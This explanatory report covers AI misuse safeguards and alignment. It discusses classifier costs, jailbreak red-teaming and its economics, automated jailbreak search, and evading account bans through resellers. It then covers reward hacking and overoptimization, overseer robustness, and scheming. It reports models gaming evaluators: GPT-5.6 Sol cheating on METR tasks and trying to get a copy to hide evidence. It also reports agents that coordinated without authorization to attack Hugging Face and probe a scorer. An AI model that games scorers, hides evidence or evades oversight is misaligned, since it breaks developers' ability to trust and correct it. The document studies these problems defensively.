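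Gleave gives two reasons why biology safeguards are ahead. Developers started with biology because their voluntary commitments focused on it, and safeguards take about a year to refine before they are ready for a product. Dangerous knowledge is also easier to separate from ordinary knowledge in biology than in chemistry. International conventions already list the chemical weapons agents, so the sensitive part is how to make them, which overlaps with ordinary industrial knowledge.

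Where harmful and legitimate requests are easy to tell apart, a developer can block a wide margin of harmless ones as well. Gleave once asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, and the system treated this as a biology question and switched him to a less capable model. Few customers will leave because of restrictions like this. A similar margin in cybersecurity would lose developers much more revenue, because code for malicious software can closely resemble code for an operating system, and programmers bring in much of that revenue.

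The effort needed to break safeguards also depends on the attacker's access to the model. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and the developer can't patch copies it doesn't control. AISI's experts broke open-weight models much faster than well-defended hosted ones. Gleave says his team has broken each leading open-weight model within a few hours, but he thinks a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Hosted models lose some of this advantage if the developer lets customers fine-tune them or use an interface without some of the safeguards.

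### What a strong classifier costs to run

A developer could make any model very hard to misuse by having it refuse almost every request, or by checking each answer with several large models. A practical safeguard must make misuse harder without costing the developer too much or turning away too many customers. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers show how this trade-off has changed.

The original version, from 2025, used one classifier to read the user's prompt and another to read the model's answer. Anthropic trained them on synthetic conversations, guided by a "constitution", a written set of rules about what is allowed and forbidden. The system added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of queries in ordinary traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report three main changes.

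The first was to read the answer together with the prompt, since some answers look harmless on their own. Cunningham and colleagues call the classifier that does this an exchange classifier. It was harder to fool than their version of the older system but cost 50% more to run.

They then arranged two classifiers in a cascade. The first checks all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to the second, which uses more compute. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the first classifier because they lead to a second check rather than a refusal. About 10% of traffic reached the second stage.

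In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, which reads the protected model's internal activity as the model generates text. The probe multiplies each internal value by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. This adds almost no computation because the model has already computed those values. In one example, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

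Harmful conversations often start harmlessly, which makes it difficult to train a probe that has to classify them before they end. Labeling every token in such a conversation "harmful" teaches the probe to flag harmless openings. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave more weight in training to the parts that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word could not cause an alarm.

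When the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the conversation, and the system combines the two scores, giving the probe 55% of the weight. The two worked well together because their errors overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers. Gleave worries that probes may fail together with other defences that rely on the same internal activity. Cunningham and colleagues' measurement doesn't fully resolve this concern, because they compared the probe with an outside classifier and not with the model's own refusal training.

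Paid red-teamers tested four versions by trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost, older system = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Share of ordinary queries refused |
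|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, as rebuilt for the test | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final version uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues emphasise this reduction, but the exchange classifier was their most compute-intensive system. Compared with the rebuilt older system, the reduction is about 29-fold. If the older system added the 23% to compute reported in 2025, the final version would add less than 1%. It refuses one ordinary query in 2,000, slightly more often than the two versions before it but far less often than the original.

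The test is good evidence that Anthropic made its safeguard much cheaper to run without weakening it, but only modest evidence that the safeguard became more robust. At the two-stage cascade's rate of discovery, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 48% chance of finding no more than one. Even at the rebuilt older system's rate, that chance would be about 12%.

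The red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and none found an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions. But the one high-risk vulnerability yielded answers to at least six, or 75%, so it may count as a universal jailbreak by a standard like that of Timm and colleagues, who require the same share.

The person who found it took 30 hours, or $3,000 at $100 an hour. All the red-teamers together spent 1,736 hours per discovery, or about $174,000. The $174,000 figure is a better estimate for an attacker who doesn't know in advance whether he will succeed, while $3,000 is closer for someone as skilled or as lucky as the winner. AISI's seven hours also covers only a successful search, so it isn't comparable to the 1,736 hours, which include unsuccessful ones.

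No participant in the paid programme found an attack that got past the two-stage cascade and obtained answers to all eight questions, but outside experts later did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Automated search and account bans

In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, reportedly for a few hundred dollars in query costs.

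Automation makes expert hours a less useful measure. An expert who needs seven hours per jailbreak has to spend them again each time the developer patches the last one. With software, most of the work is in writing the program, which only has to be done once. If that took 500 hours at $100 an hour, the first jailbreak would cost $50,000 plus queries. Over a hundred jailbreaks, the labor would average $500 each. If the program's author shared it, other attackers would pay for little more than the queries, and the gap between experts and novices would shrink.

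A price of a few hundred dollars would mean that Timm and colleagues' lower bound of $14,200 greatly overstates the cost for an attacker with better software. It would not contradict the bound, which applies to random draws from a fixed pool.

However, automated search may be easier to notice than to block. When Cunningham and colleagues counted attempts, they included only participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people using the programme for something else. That threshold is a hundred times the refusal rate in ordinary traffic. Over 200 queries, an attacker above the threshold would get more than 10 refusals, while the average customer would get 0.1. A biologist doing legitimate work might get several, so a developer would need to read the conversations before banning anyone.

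Bans would then add to the cost of the search. If a search needs 100,000 queries, the safeguards refuse half of them, and the developer closes an account after 50 refusals, the attacker would go through 1,000 accounts. Replacing them would add $2,000 at $2 per account, or $25,000 at $25 per account. At the higher price, the accounts would cost far more than the queries. A search that produced fewer refusals would need fewer accounts.

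Replacement accounts are currently cheap. Gleave points out that Anthropic blocks accounts based in China, yet everyone he knows there has an account, because resellers make bans easy to get around. He proposes a minimum deposit, which would make each lost account more expensive without requiring customers to prove who they are. Resellers would still be a problem if they mixed an attacker's queries with those of many ordinary customers, because the refusals would be harder to trace to one person.

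A developer can also respond to a suspicious user without closing the account. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. This makes the search for a jailbreak harder as it goes on, and a mistaken flag harms an honest customer less than a ban would.

### Bounties as a price

A bug bounty is a payment for reporting a flaw to the company that can fix it. Cunningham and colleagues offered up to $25,000 in some campaigns and up to $35,000 in others, with larger payments for attacks that answered more of the eight questions.

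These sums are the most that one buyer offered, under its own rules about what counts as a jailbreak, so they don't show what one would sell for. FAR.AI likewise warns that the dollar figures on its leaderboard measure how hard an attack is to find, not what anyone would pay for it.

A bounty can still provide some evidence about the cost of an attack. If one person had done all 1,736 hours of work against the final version and won the full $35,000, they would have earned about $20 an hour. An expert who can earn $100 an hour elsewhere would make less from the bounty than from other work if the search took more than 350 hours. When a prize like this goes unclaimed, the jailbreak may be very hard to find, or the people who could find it may have had better-paid work.

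Bounties may also raise the price criminals pay for jailbreaks. Someone who can legally sell a jailbreak to the developer for $35,000 has little reason to sell it to a fraudster for less. A fraudster who matched that offer and made 95 cents of profit per use, as in the earlier break-even example, would need 36,843 uses to recover the money. Bounties have this effect only if the finder qualifies for one and would rather deal with the developer. They don't stop an attacker who finds a jailbreak and keeps it.

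### Models released since August 2026

In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 12 attempts per success against Astra, compared with 2 or 3 against Sol.

That would be a useful improvement, but OpenAI chose the tests, and a refusal rate on a fixed set of attacks doesn't measure how hard it is to find a new one. Results also depend heavily on the test. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, yet the model still let through two-fifths of the requests in OpenAI's set.

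F5's security index covers more developers. In August 2026, it placed Claude Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, which agrees with FAR.AI's ranking. A later edition puts Grok 4.7 third, with a score of 93.31, and Claude Fable 5.1 seventh. F5 sells security products, and its index doesn't measure what an attack costs. But if the scores from the two editions are comparable, Grok's developer, xAI, went from the bottom of the index to near the top within a few months. That would support FAR.AI's view that the weakest developers could catch up by adopting defences that their competitors already use.

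## Why aligning advanced systems may require robustness to strong optimizers

### An adversary with no outside option

A developer can deter many criminals by making misuse unprofitable, but cannot deter a training process in a similar way. Reinforcement learning makes outputs more common when the overseer scores them highly, even if they are bad outputs that the overseer has misjudged. Researchers call this reward hacking.

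Training can favour hacked answers over correct ones that earn the same reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which this happens when overseers only pass or fail an answer. One reason might be that the model finds hacked answers more often. If it comes across a hacked answer ten times as often as a correct one, the hacked answer initially gets about ten times as much reinforcement.

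Training also has no point at which searching for the overseer's mistakes stops being worth the expense. The developer has already decided to generate and score millions of outputs, so the search adds no cost. Making the overseer twice as hard to fool will probably delay the first success, but it won't end the search.

The length of the run does limit the search. If fooling the overseer takes ten billion random tries on average and the run makes ten million, the chance of one or more successes is about 0.1%. So the work factor still applies in a sense, because an overseer is good enough if fooling it takes much more search than the run contains. But here the developer pays for the adversary's search and often wants more of it, because longer training can make the model more capable. An overseer that was good enough for one run may not be good enough for a run a hundred times as long.

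### How search finds rare mistakes

Suppose an overseer misjudges one random output in a million. The chance that at least one of N independent outputs fools it is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^N.

If an overseer errs on one output in a million, the chance of at least one error is 63% over a million outputs and 99.3% over five million. A developer who tested the overseer on 10,000 random outputs before training would have only a 1% chance of seeing an error. To keep the chance of any error below 1% over a million outputs, the overseer would have to err less than once in 100 million.

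Random search is the slowest way to find an output that fools an overseer. Suppose an output must have 20 particular features to fool the overseer, and a random output has each of them with probability one half. About one random output in a million has all 20. But if each feature raises the overseer's score a little, a guided search can change one feature at a time and keep the changes that help, which takes about 20 tries. Requiring 40 such features would make random search take about a million times longer, but guided search only twice as long.

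This advantage depends on partial success raising the score. If the score stayed flat until all 20 features were present, guided search would do no better than chance. Real training probably falls between these cases, since scores are noisy and features interact.

When an output fools the overseer, the harm comes mainly from reinforcement, which can turn a rare output into a common one. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses an idealized form of reinforcement learning that multiplies each output's probability by e^(βs), then rescales the results to add up to one. Here s is the overseer's score and β sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. If a bad output starts with a probability of one in a million and scores five points above all the others, the trained model produces it 2% of the time at β = 2 and 77% of the time at β = 3.

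The overseer's error rate on the original model's outputs was one in a million throughout, so measuring it in advance would have provided little information about the trained model. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of systems that check the work of robots, describes the same problem. Once training optimizes against a checker, the checker overestimates the gains, and the accuracy measured at its release no longer holds.

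### FAR.AI's argument about helpers

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* extends this concern from reward models to most proposals for aligning advanced AI. It calls the system that developers want to deploy the main system, and the models that help to train or check it the helpers. The argument has three steps:

1. Most alignment proposals rely on at least one helper.
2. An adversary with moderate resources can exploit any current machine learning system that does a non-trivial task.
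3. If the main system exploits its helpers, the developer may train or approve a system that isn't aligned.

The argument requires robustness in the helper systems more than in the main system. FAR.AI thinks an aligned main system would not necessarily be dangerous if outsiders could trick it, but worries about what hostile states might do with such a system.

The second step was a best guess based on the record up to 2023, when FAR.AI knew of no system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that robustness would be solved before transformative AI arrives, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. These estimates are subjective and use FAR.AI's lenient standard of robustness, which tolerates lesser failures.

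How likely a main system is to exploit a helper depends on its ability and its incentive. Ability comes from computing power and from knowledge of the helper, which can range from a rough idea of the tests to full access to the helper's weights. A system has an incentive if fooling the helper improves its training score, or if it has goals of its own and knows that something is checking it. FAR.AI rated five families of methods:

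| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit the helper | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge work they could not judge alone | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
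| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Reinforcement learning on a learned reward ranks high because fooling the reward model raises the score that training maximizes. Even a simple training algorithm may find ways to fool the reward model, since many programs that find adversarial examples are much simpler than the networks they fool. Scalable oversight gets the same rating. It can protect people from outputs that would have deceived them without an AI assistant's help, but training still rewards any output that deceives both the person and the assistant.

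In imitation learning, the model learns to reproduce examples of good behaviour. Training does not favour an answer that would impress a careless judge unless it resembles the examples. The closest equivalent to reward hacking is overfitting to the examples, which is fairly harmless. However, performance levels off at around the human level, so developers have a reason to add reinforcement learning if they want a system to do much better. Imitation is also not entirely safe, because a model could still develop its own goals and try to hide them from inspection tools.

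Imitative iterated distillation and amplification starts with a model trained by imitation. The model answers hard questions by putting smaller ones to copies of itself, and developers train a new model on the results. The model is well able to exploit its copies because they share its weaknesses. But it has little incentive to do so, because it does better by avoiding questions they are likely to get wrong. Still, if one copy gives a corrupted answer, the error could spread to all the answers that build on it.

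An auditing tool, such as a program that inspects a finished model for hidden goals, doesn't supply a training score. But if developers change the training and try again whenever a model fails, they can still end up selecting a bad model that passes the audit. Suppose an audit wrongly passes a bad model 10% of the time. If ten successive versions are all bad and the errors are independent, there is about a 65% chance that at least one passes. FAR.AI expects developers to keep retrying because they will be reluctant to discard an expensive model that has failed one check.

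All these ratings are judgements rather than measurements. The contrast between reinforcement learning and imitation follows from how the two methods work, while the ratings for amplification and auditing depend more on guesses about systems that nobody had built. Developers also often train a model on human demonstrations before reinforcement learning, and the risk then depends on how much reinforcement learning they add.

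### Measuring overoptimization

If training optimizes an imperfect score too strongly, true quality can fall while the score keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on preference labels from this model and optimized a language model against the proxies.

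One way of optimizing was best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. A larger n means more optimization pressure. Gao and colleagues measured this pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the optimized system produces answers with the same probabilities as the original model and grows as the two move apart. For best-of-n it is

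KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

where log is the natural logarithm. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold reward follows

R(d) = d(a − bd).

The reward is measured relative to the original model, so R(0) = 0. The coefficient a gives the initial rate of improvement, and b determines how quickly the proxy's mistakes reduce it. The gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, for example, it peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and returns to zero at d = 10. Beyond that point, the answers are worse than the original model's.

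Small changes in b make a large difference to how much search is safe. Lowering b from 0.2 to 0.1 moves the peak from about 1,400 candidate answers (d = 2.5) to about 200 billion. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after testing up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, d(a − b log d) fitted better, and it also rises and then falls.

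As the number of parameters in the proxy reward model grew, b fell smoothly, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a gradual improvement in robustness. The size of the model under optimization mattered less. Versions with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same KL divergence. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that a more capable model need not exploit a fixed overseer faster, although the comparison covered only two sizes.

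For quality to decline as a proxy's score rises, the proxy usually has to be wrong in a systematic way that gets worse as outputs become more extreme. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after answers have become tediously long. Random errors alone don't explain the decline. If the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of any gain in the score is a gain in quality, so quality still rises.

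Gao and colleagues warned against extrapolating their curves to much more capable systems. Their language models couldn't deliberately manipulate a reward model, and they thought the trends might break down for models that could. Their gold reward also came from another model, so the experiment left out cases in which people themselves approve of the wrong answer.

Some newer methods train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that overoptimization still occurs with these methods. The formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fitted them, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for the gold reward.

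### How much data a safe overseer needs

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data improved the proxy but couldn't give a clean law for it. Aouad and colleagues propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K).

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. Once K exceeds roughly log M, the comparisons contain too little information for further improvement, and more optimization risks making the result worse.

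The amount of useful optimization, K, grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles K but raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. In best-of-n selection, K is close to log n − 1, so the number of candidates worth searching grows at most in proportion to the number of comparisons. Making it worthwhile to search a thousand times as many answers would therefore require at least a thousand times as much preference data. Generating answers takes only computing time, but reliable human comparisons are expensive.

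Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 candidate answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy with noise-free preferences, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward. Plain log M explained 99.0%, while growth in proportion to M explained only 57%. The data therefore support slow growth much more strongly than the exact formula. As in the 2022 study, no people rated the answers.

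### Weak and strong overseers in recent training

Best-of-n selection leaves the model unchanged. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) instead studied models as they were trained on medical and scientific questions. The overseer, called a verifier, checked each answer against a list of criteria and rewarded the model for each one it judged satisfied. Three frontier models from different developers formed a reference panel that had no influence on the training.

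At regular intervals during training, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of the verifier's newly credited criteria for which all three panel members rejected the credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. On a separate medical benchmark, quality peaked at step 200, and by step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its improvement. The verifier's own scores kept rising, so they did not reveal the problem.

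GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger verifier, did much better. The share of wrongly credited gains stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend, and quality on the medical benchmark was still improving when training ended. This is some of the best evidence against the view that any flaw in an overseer will eventually ruin training. But the model under training had only 7 billion parameters. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak verifier in much the same way as the small one. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test a model more capable than its overseer, which is the situation that worries alignment researchers most.

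The stronger verifier made about a seventh as many mistakes, but of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions. Both wrongly gave credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, left the required point unstated, or were merely on the right topic. An accurate verifier also couldn't make up for an incomplete list of criteria. Judges who used the list preferred the trained model, but judges who didn't preferred the original, because training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise.

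Developers may be able to predict some of these failures. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes an artificial task, based on rules for granting access, in which a program can compute the correct reward exactly. The paper degrades the verifier in seven ways and trains models against each version. An audit of the verifier's errors before training, together with a short pilot run, predicted what kind of reward hacking would follow. Such an audit is much harder when nobody can compute the correct reward, as is the case for most work people would want an advanced system to do.

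### Models that target the scorer

By 2026, frontier models were exploiting weaknesses in the tests meant to measure them. METR (2026), which evaluates frontier models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains.

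GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In some cases the model obtained information about hidden tests or found source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

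| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. An automatic scorer that accepted the cheating would have overstated the model's time horizon more than twentyfold, and training against such a scorer would have reinforced the cheating. METR caught many of the attempts, but it can't know how many it missed. It also notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

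In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, when about 1,200 of them started to communicate through an unauthorized message board. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the test's scorer worked, and less at stealing answers.

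Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, but didn't have time to check the classifications carefully. Of the 100 agents, 97 expressed interest in information about the scorer or access to it, and for about 60 this seemed to be the main motive. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, so they could pass only by influencing the scorer. The agents knew that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back for ethical reasons, but most carried on.

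These agents put a great deal of effort into finding flaws in an overseer, and the difficulty did little to discourage them. But they didn't always try to maximize their own scores. Some risked or gave up their own chance of passing to get information that might help the others.

Neither case is good evidence of scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while working towards different ones. An agent that cheats to pass a test may only want to pass it. The agents in the Hugging Face attack did try to hide evidence, but mostly from an automatic scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. In a summary of the full report, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

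The cases also don't show that flawed overseers in training caused this behaviour. That explanation is plausible, since training that rewards a model for satisfying scorers could teach it to look for their weaknesses. But the investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of how the behaviour arose, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

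### Failures at a chosen moment

A separate argument for robustness is based on the risk of scheming, in which the trained model itself is the adversary. A capable system with its own goals might behave well almost all the time and misbehave only on the rare occasion when it has the most to gain. Its average error rate would then be a poor measure of how dangerous it is.

Suppose one system handles ten million tasks and makes 1,000 random mistakes that cost $100 each, or $100,000 in total. Another handles the same number but deliberately fails on one task it selects, which costs $1 billion. The second system's error rate is a thousand times lower. A developer who checked 10,000 of its tasks at random would have a 0.1% chance of including the one it failed. If the system could detect when the developer was checking, the chance might be close to zero.

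An ordinary test estimates average harm, weighting each situation by how often it comes up. A system that chooses when to cause harm looks for the situation where it can do the most harm, however rare. The relevant quantity is then close to max H(x), the maximum in the definition of worst-case robustness, at least over the situations the system will meet and can recognize.

Reward hacking requires only a search and a flawed score, not goals or awareness, so overoptimization can ruin a model that has no hidden aims. A scheming model, by contrast, could emerge even if the overseer scored every output in training correctly, because behaving well would be the best way for it to get through training. A better reward model, or stopping a run before quality declines, would therefore help against overoptimization but might do nothing about a model that was waiting for an opportunity to misbehave.

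A scheming system, unlike a training algorithm, might also be deterred by consequences. If its developers would retrain it or shut it down after a failed attempt, it would have a reason to hold back. But it could wait with little to lose until detection seemed less likely, so deterrence might only postpone the attempt.

Such an attempt would be difficult. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* points out that the system might know little about the checks it faced and couldn't practise against them. It might still succeed, because attacks developed against one model sometimes work on another. For example, FAR.AI's attack on one Go program won about 3% of its games against two others without any adjustment. A single system with a 3% chance would probably fail, but if many copies each tried, the chance that at least one succeeded would be higher.

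METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had some of the abilities that scheming would require. The model often reasoned about how its evaluation worked, and the incidents that OpenAI shared included attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was still somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, since OpenAI's monitoring had caught and reported it. METR would worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. It doesn't think pre-release testing can rule this out, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

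## When an imperfect overseer is good enough for alignment

Some alignment researchers think an overseer can be good enough without being right about every input, as long as it holds up under the pressure a training run actually applies. A safe that takes a burglar an hour to open is good enough if a guard walks past every half hour. Similarly, a reward model with many flaws may still do its job if somebody corrects it before the model being trained learns to exploit the harmful flaws.

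### Greenblatt and Gleave on reward models

Ryan Greenblatt defended this view in 2023, in the comments on the LessWrong version of *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI replied. They mainly discussed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which optimizes a language model against a reward model trained on people's judgements. In online RLHF, people keep judging new answers during training.

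Greenblatt denied that online RLHF needs a robust reward model. If the language model finds an answer that the reward model wrongly scores highly, similar answers will soon turn up among those people judge. People will mark those answers down, and training on those judgements will correct the reward model. The reward model only has to be right on average about the answers the current model gives, and each batch of judgements makes it safe to optimize a little further. With a flawed reward model, the developer therefore needs more judgements. Greenblatt called this a problem of sample efficiency, or how much training gets out of each judgement. He thought sample efficiency was improving as models grew and that developers had commercial reasons to improve it further. The people judging answers must still be hard for the model to fool, but he considered that a different problem.

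Gleave agreed up to a point, but thought the number of judgements might be enormous, depending on how corrections generalize. If 20 features of an answer can mislead the reward model, there are about a million combinations of them. If each correction fixes only one combination, people may have to correct most of the million, which would take up to about 17,500 hours at a minute each. If the reward model instead learns which features are misleading, 20 corrections may be enough, which would take 20 minutes. Gleave said that if corrections generalize badly, a developer might as well drop the reward model and have people score the outputs directly. He also pointed out that adversarial training deliberately looks for failures and still leaves models vulnerable, so he saw no reason why RLHF, which only comes across failures by chance, should do better.

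Greenblatt and Gleave also disagreed about how much harm a hacked reward model does. Greenblatt expected little harm beyond a worse product. He thought the problem would show up early, because even simple models can exploit a reward model, and that developers would fix it to protect their sales. Gleave worried more about lasting effects on the model. When a developer accidentally rewards bad behaviour, training strengthens whatever part of the model produced it. A later correction might remove that part, or it might train it to fool the overseer better.

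In a later exchange, Gleave moved closer to Greenblatt's view and accepted that for ordinary RLHF the problem is one of sample efficiency. At worst, the model would move from one exploit to the next, which he called "useless, but probably not that dangerous". But he thought sample efficiency might already be poor, since models at the time were still far from aligned.

Gleave's remaining concerns were mostly about work beyond human level. He thought RLHF needed little data because it mainly brought out abilities the model already had before RLHF. Teaching a new ability would take much more training, and people couldn't supply judgements fast enough. The developer would therefore rely on the reward model for longer stretches, and the language model would learn to exploit it. Greenblatt doubted that new abilities would be necessary, because a model that predicts human writing very well probably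 has to be smarter than the people who wrote it. Bringing out what it already knows might therefore be enough for superhuman performance.

Later evidence favours Gleave on one technical point. Greenblatt suggested that direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model, should remove the concern about RLHF. Gleave suspected that the reward hacking would remain but become implicit, and the 2024 study of such methods did find overoptimization.

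### How fresh feedback limits the search

Online feedback divides a long search into short ones:

1. The developer trains the model against the current reward model for a fixed number of steps.
2. People judge a sample of the new model's outputs.
3. The developer updates the reward model with their judgements and returns to step 1.

The reward model has to stay reliable only until its next update. The safe interval between updates depends on how fast an exploit spreads. In the table below, an exploit starts in one output in a million, and each training step doubles its odds. The last column gives the chance that a random sample of 1,000 outputs contains at least one example of the exploit.

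| Training steps | Share of outputs that use the exploit | Chance that people see it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.003% | 3% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 64% |
| 15 | 3.2% | almost 100% |
| 20 | 51% | almost 100% |

A developer who updates the reward model every five steps will almost certainly see the exploit by step 15, when it appears in about 3% of outputs. One who updates every 40 steps will also see it, but by then the model will have spent 20 steps using it most of the time and being rewarded for it. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Greenblatt's argument doesn't require anyone to find the flaw in advance, because training makes a flaw that was practically invisible at the start common enough to notice.

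The method works only if people recognize the exploit when they see it. If they recognize one example in a hundred, then at step 15 they will see about 32 examples and have only a 27% chance of recognizing any. At step 20, they will probably recognize about five out of 512 and approve the rest, so the new judgements will teach the reward model that the exploit is good. More frequent updates won't help. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* raises the same problem, and notes that a model may learn to trick people.

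Scalable oversight is meant for such cases, and Greenblatt thought his argument covered it too. Gleave disagreed, because people can't correct an AI assistant on questions they can't answer themselves. He thought the most promising response was to build an overseer that abstains on suspicious inputs, then use the oversight procedure to resolve them. Recognizing suspicious inputs is probably easier than judging them correctly, but Gleave considered recognizing them an unsolved problem too.

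Fresh feedback can also arrive too late to undo the damage. To avoid this, Gleave proposed rolling the model back. The developer trains it against the current reward model, collects judgements on the result, returns the model to its earlier state and trains it again with the improved reward model. The developer repeats this until people approve of the outcome, and only then moves on. The model that goes forward should never have been rewarded for an exploit that people caught. Gleave expected this to take many more judgements than ordinary RLHF, and suggested using the number of extra judgements to measure how much a lack of robustness slows developers down. Greenblatt asked what safety benefit it would bring apart from sample efficiency, since he didn't think temporary reward hacking would do lasting harm.

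The 2026 experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues give some evidence about how long an overseer can go between updates, although they kept the overseer fixed within each run. With the weak overseer, an update before step 200 would have come before quality declined, though by then the overseer was already wrongly giving credit on many criteria. With the stronger overseer, quality had not declined by the end of training. Both results fit Greenblatt's claim that an overseer only needs to be accurate enough for the model it is currently judging.

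### How a KL penalty limits the search

Developers also limit how far training can move a model from its starting point. They subtract a penalty from the reward, so that training maximizes

average score − (1/β) × KL,

where KL is the divergence between the trained model and the base model. A small β makes drifting expensive. The best possible solution is the idealized form of training that Aouad and colleagues used, which weights each output by e^(βs). Gleave thought the penalty was the main reason RLHF might not need a robust reward model.

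A limit on KL also limits how common a rare failure can become. Raising the probability of some kind of output from p to q requires a divergence of at least

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

If the base model produces a bad output once in a million answers, the limits are as follows.

| KL divergence allowed | Highest possible share of bad outputs |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% |
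| 1 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 76% |

The guarantee is valuable because it holds however badly the reward model errs, but it is weak unless the model stays very close to where it started. Even with a divergence of 0.1, the bad output can become 12,000 times as common. Long tasks make this worse because divergence adds up, so a divergence of only 0.01 per token reaches 100 after 10,000 tokens.

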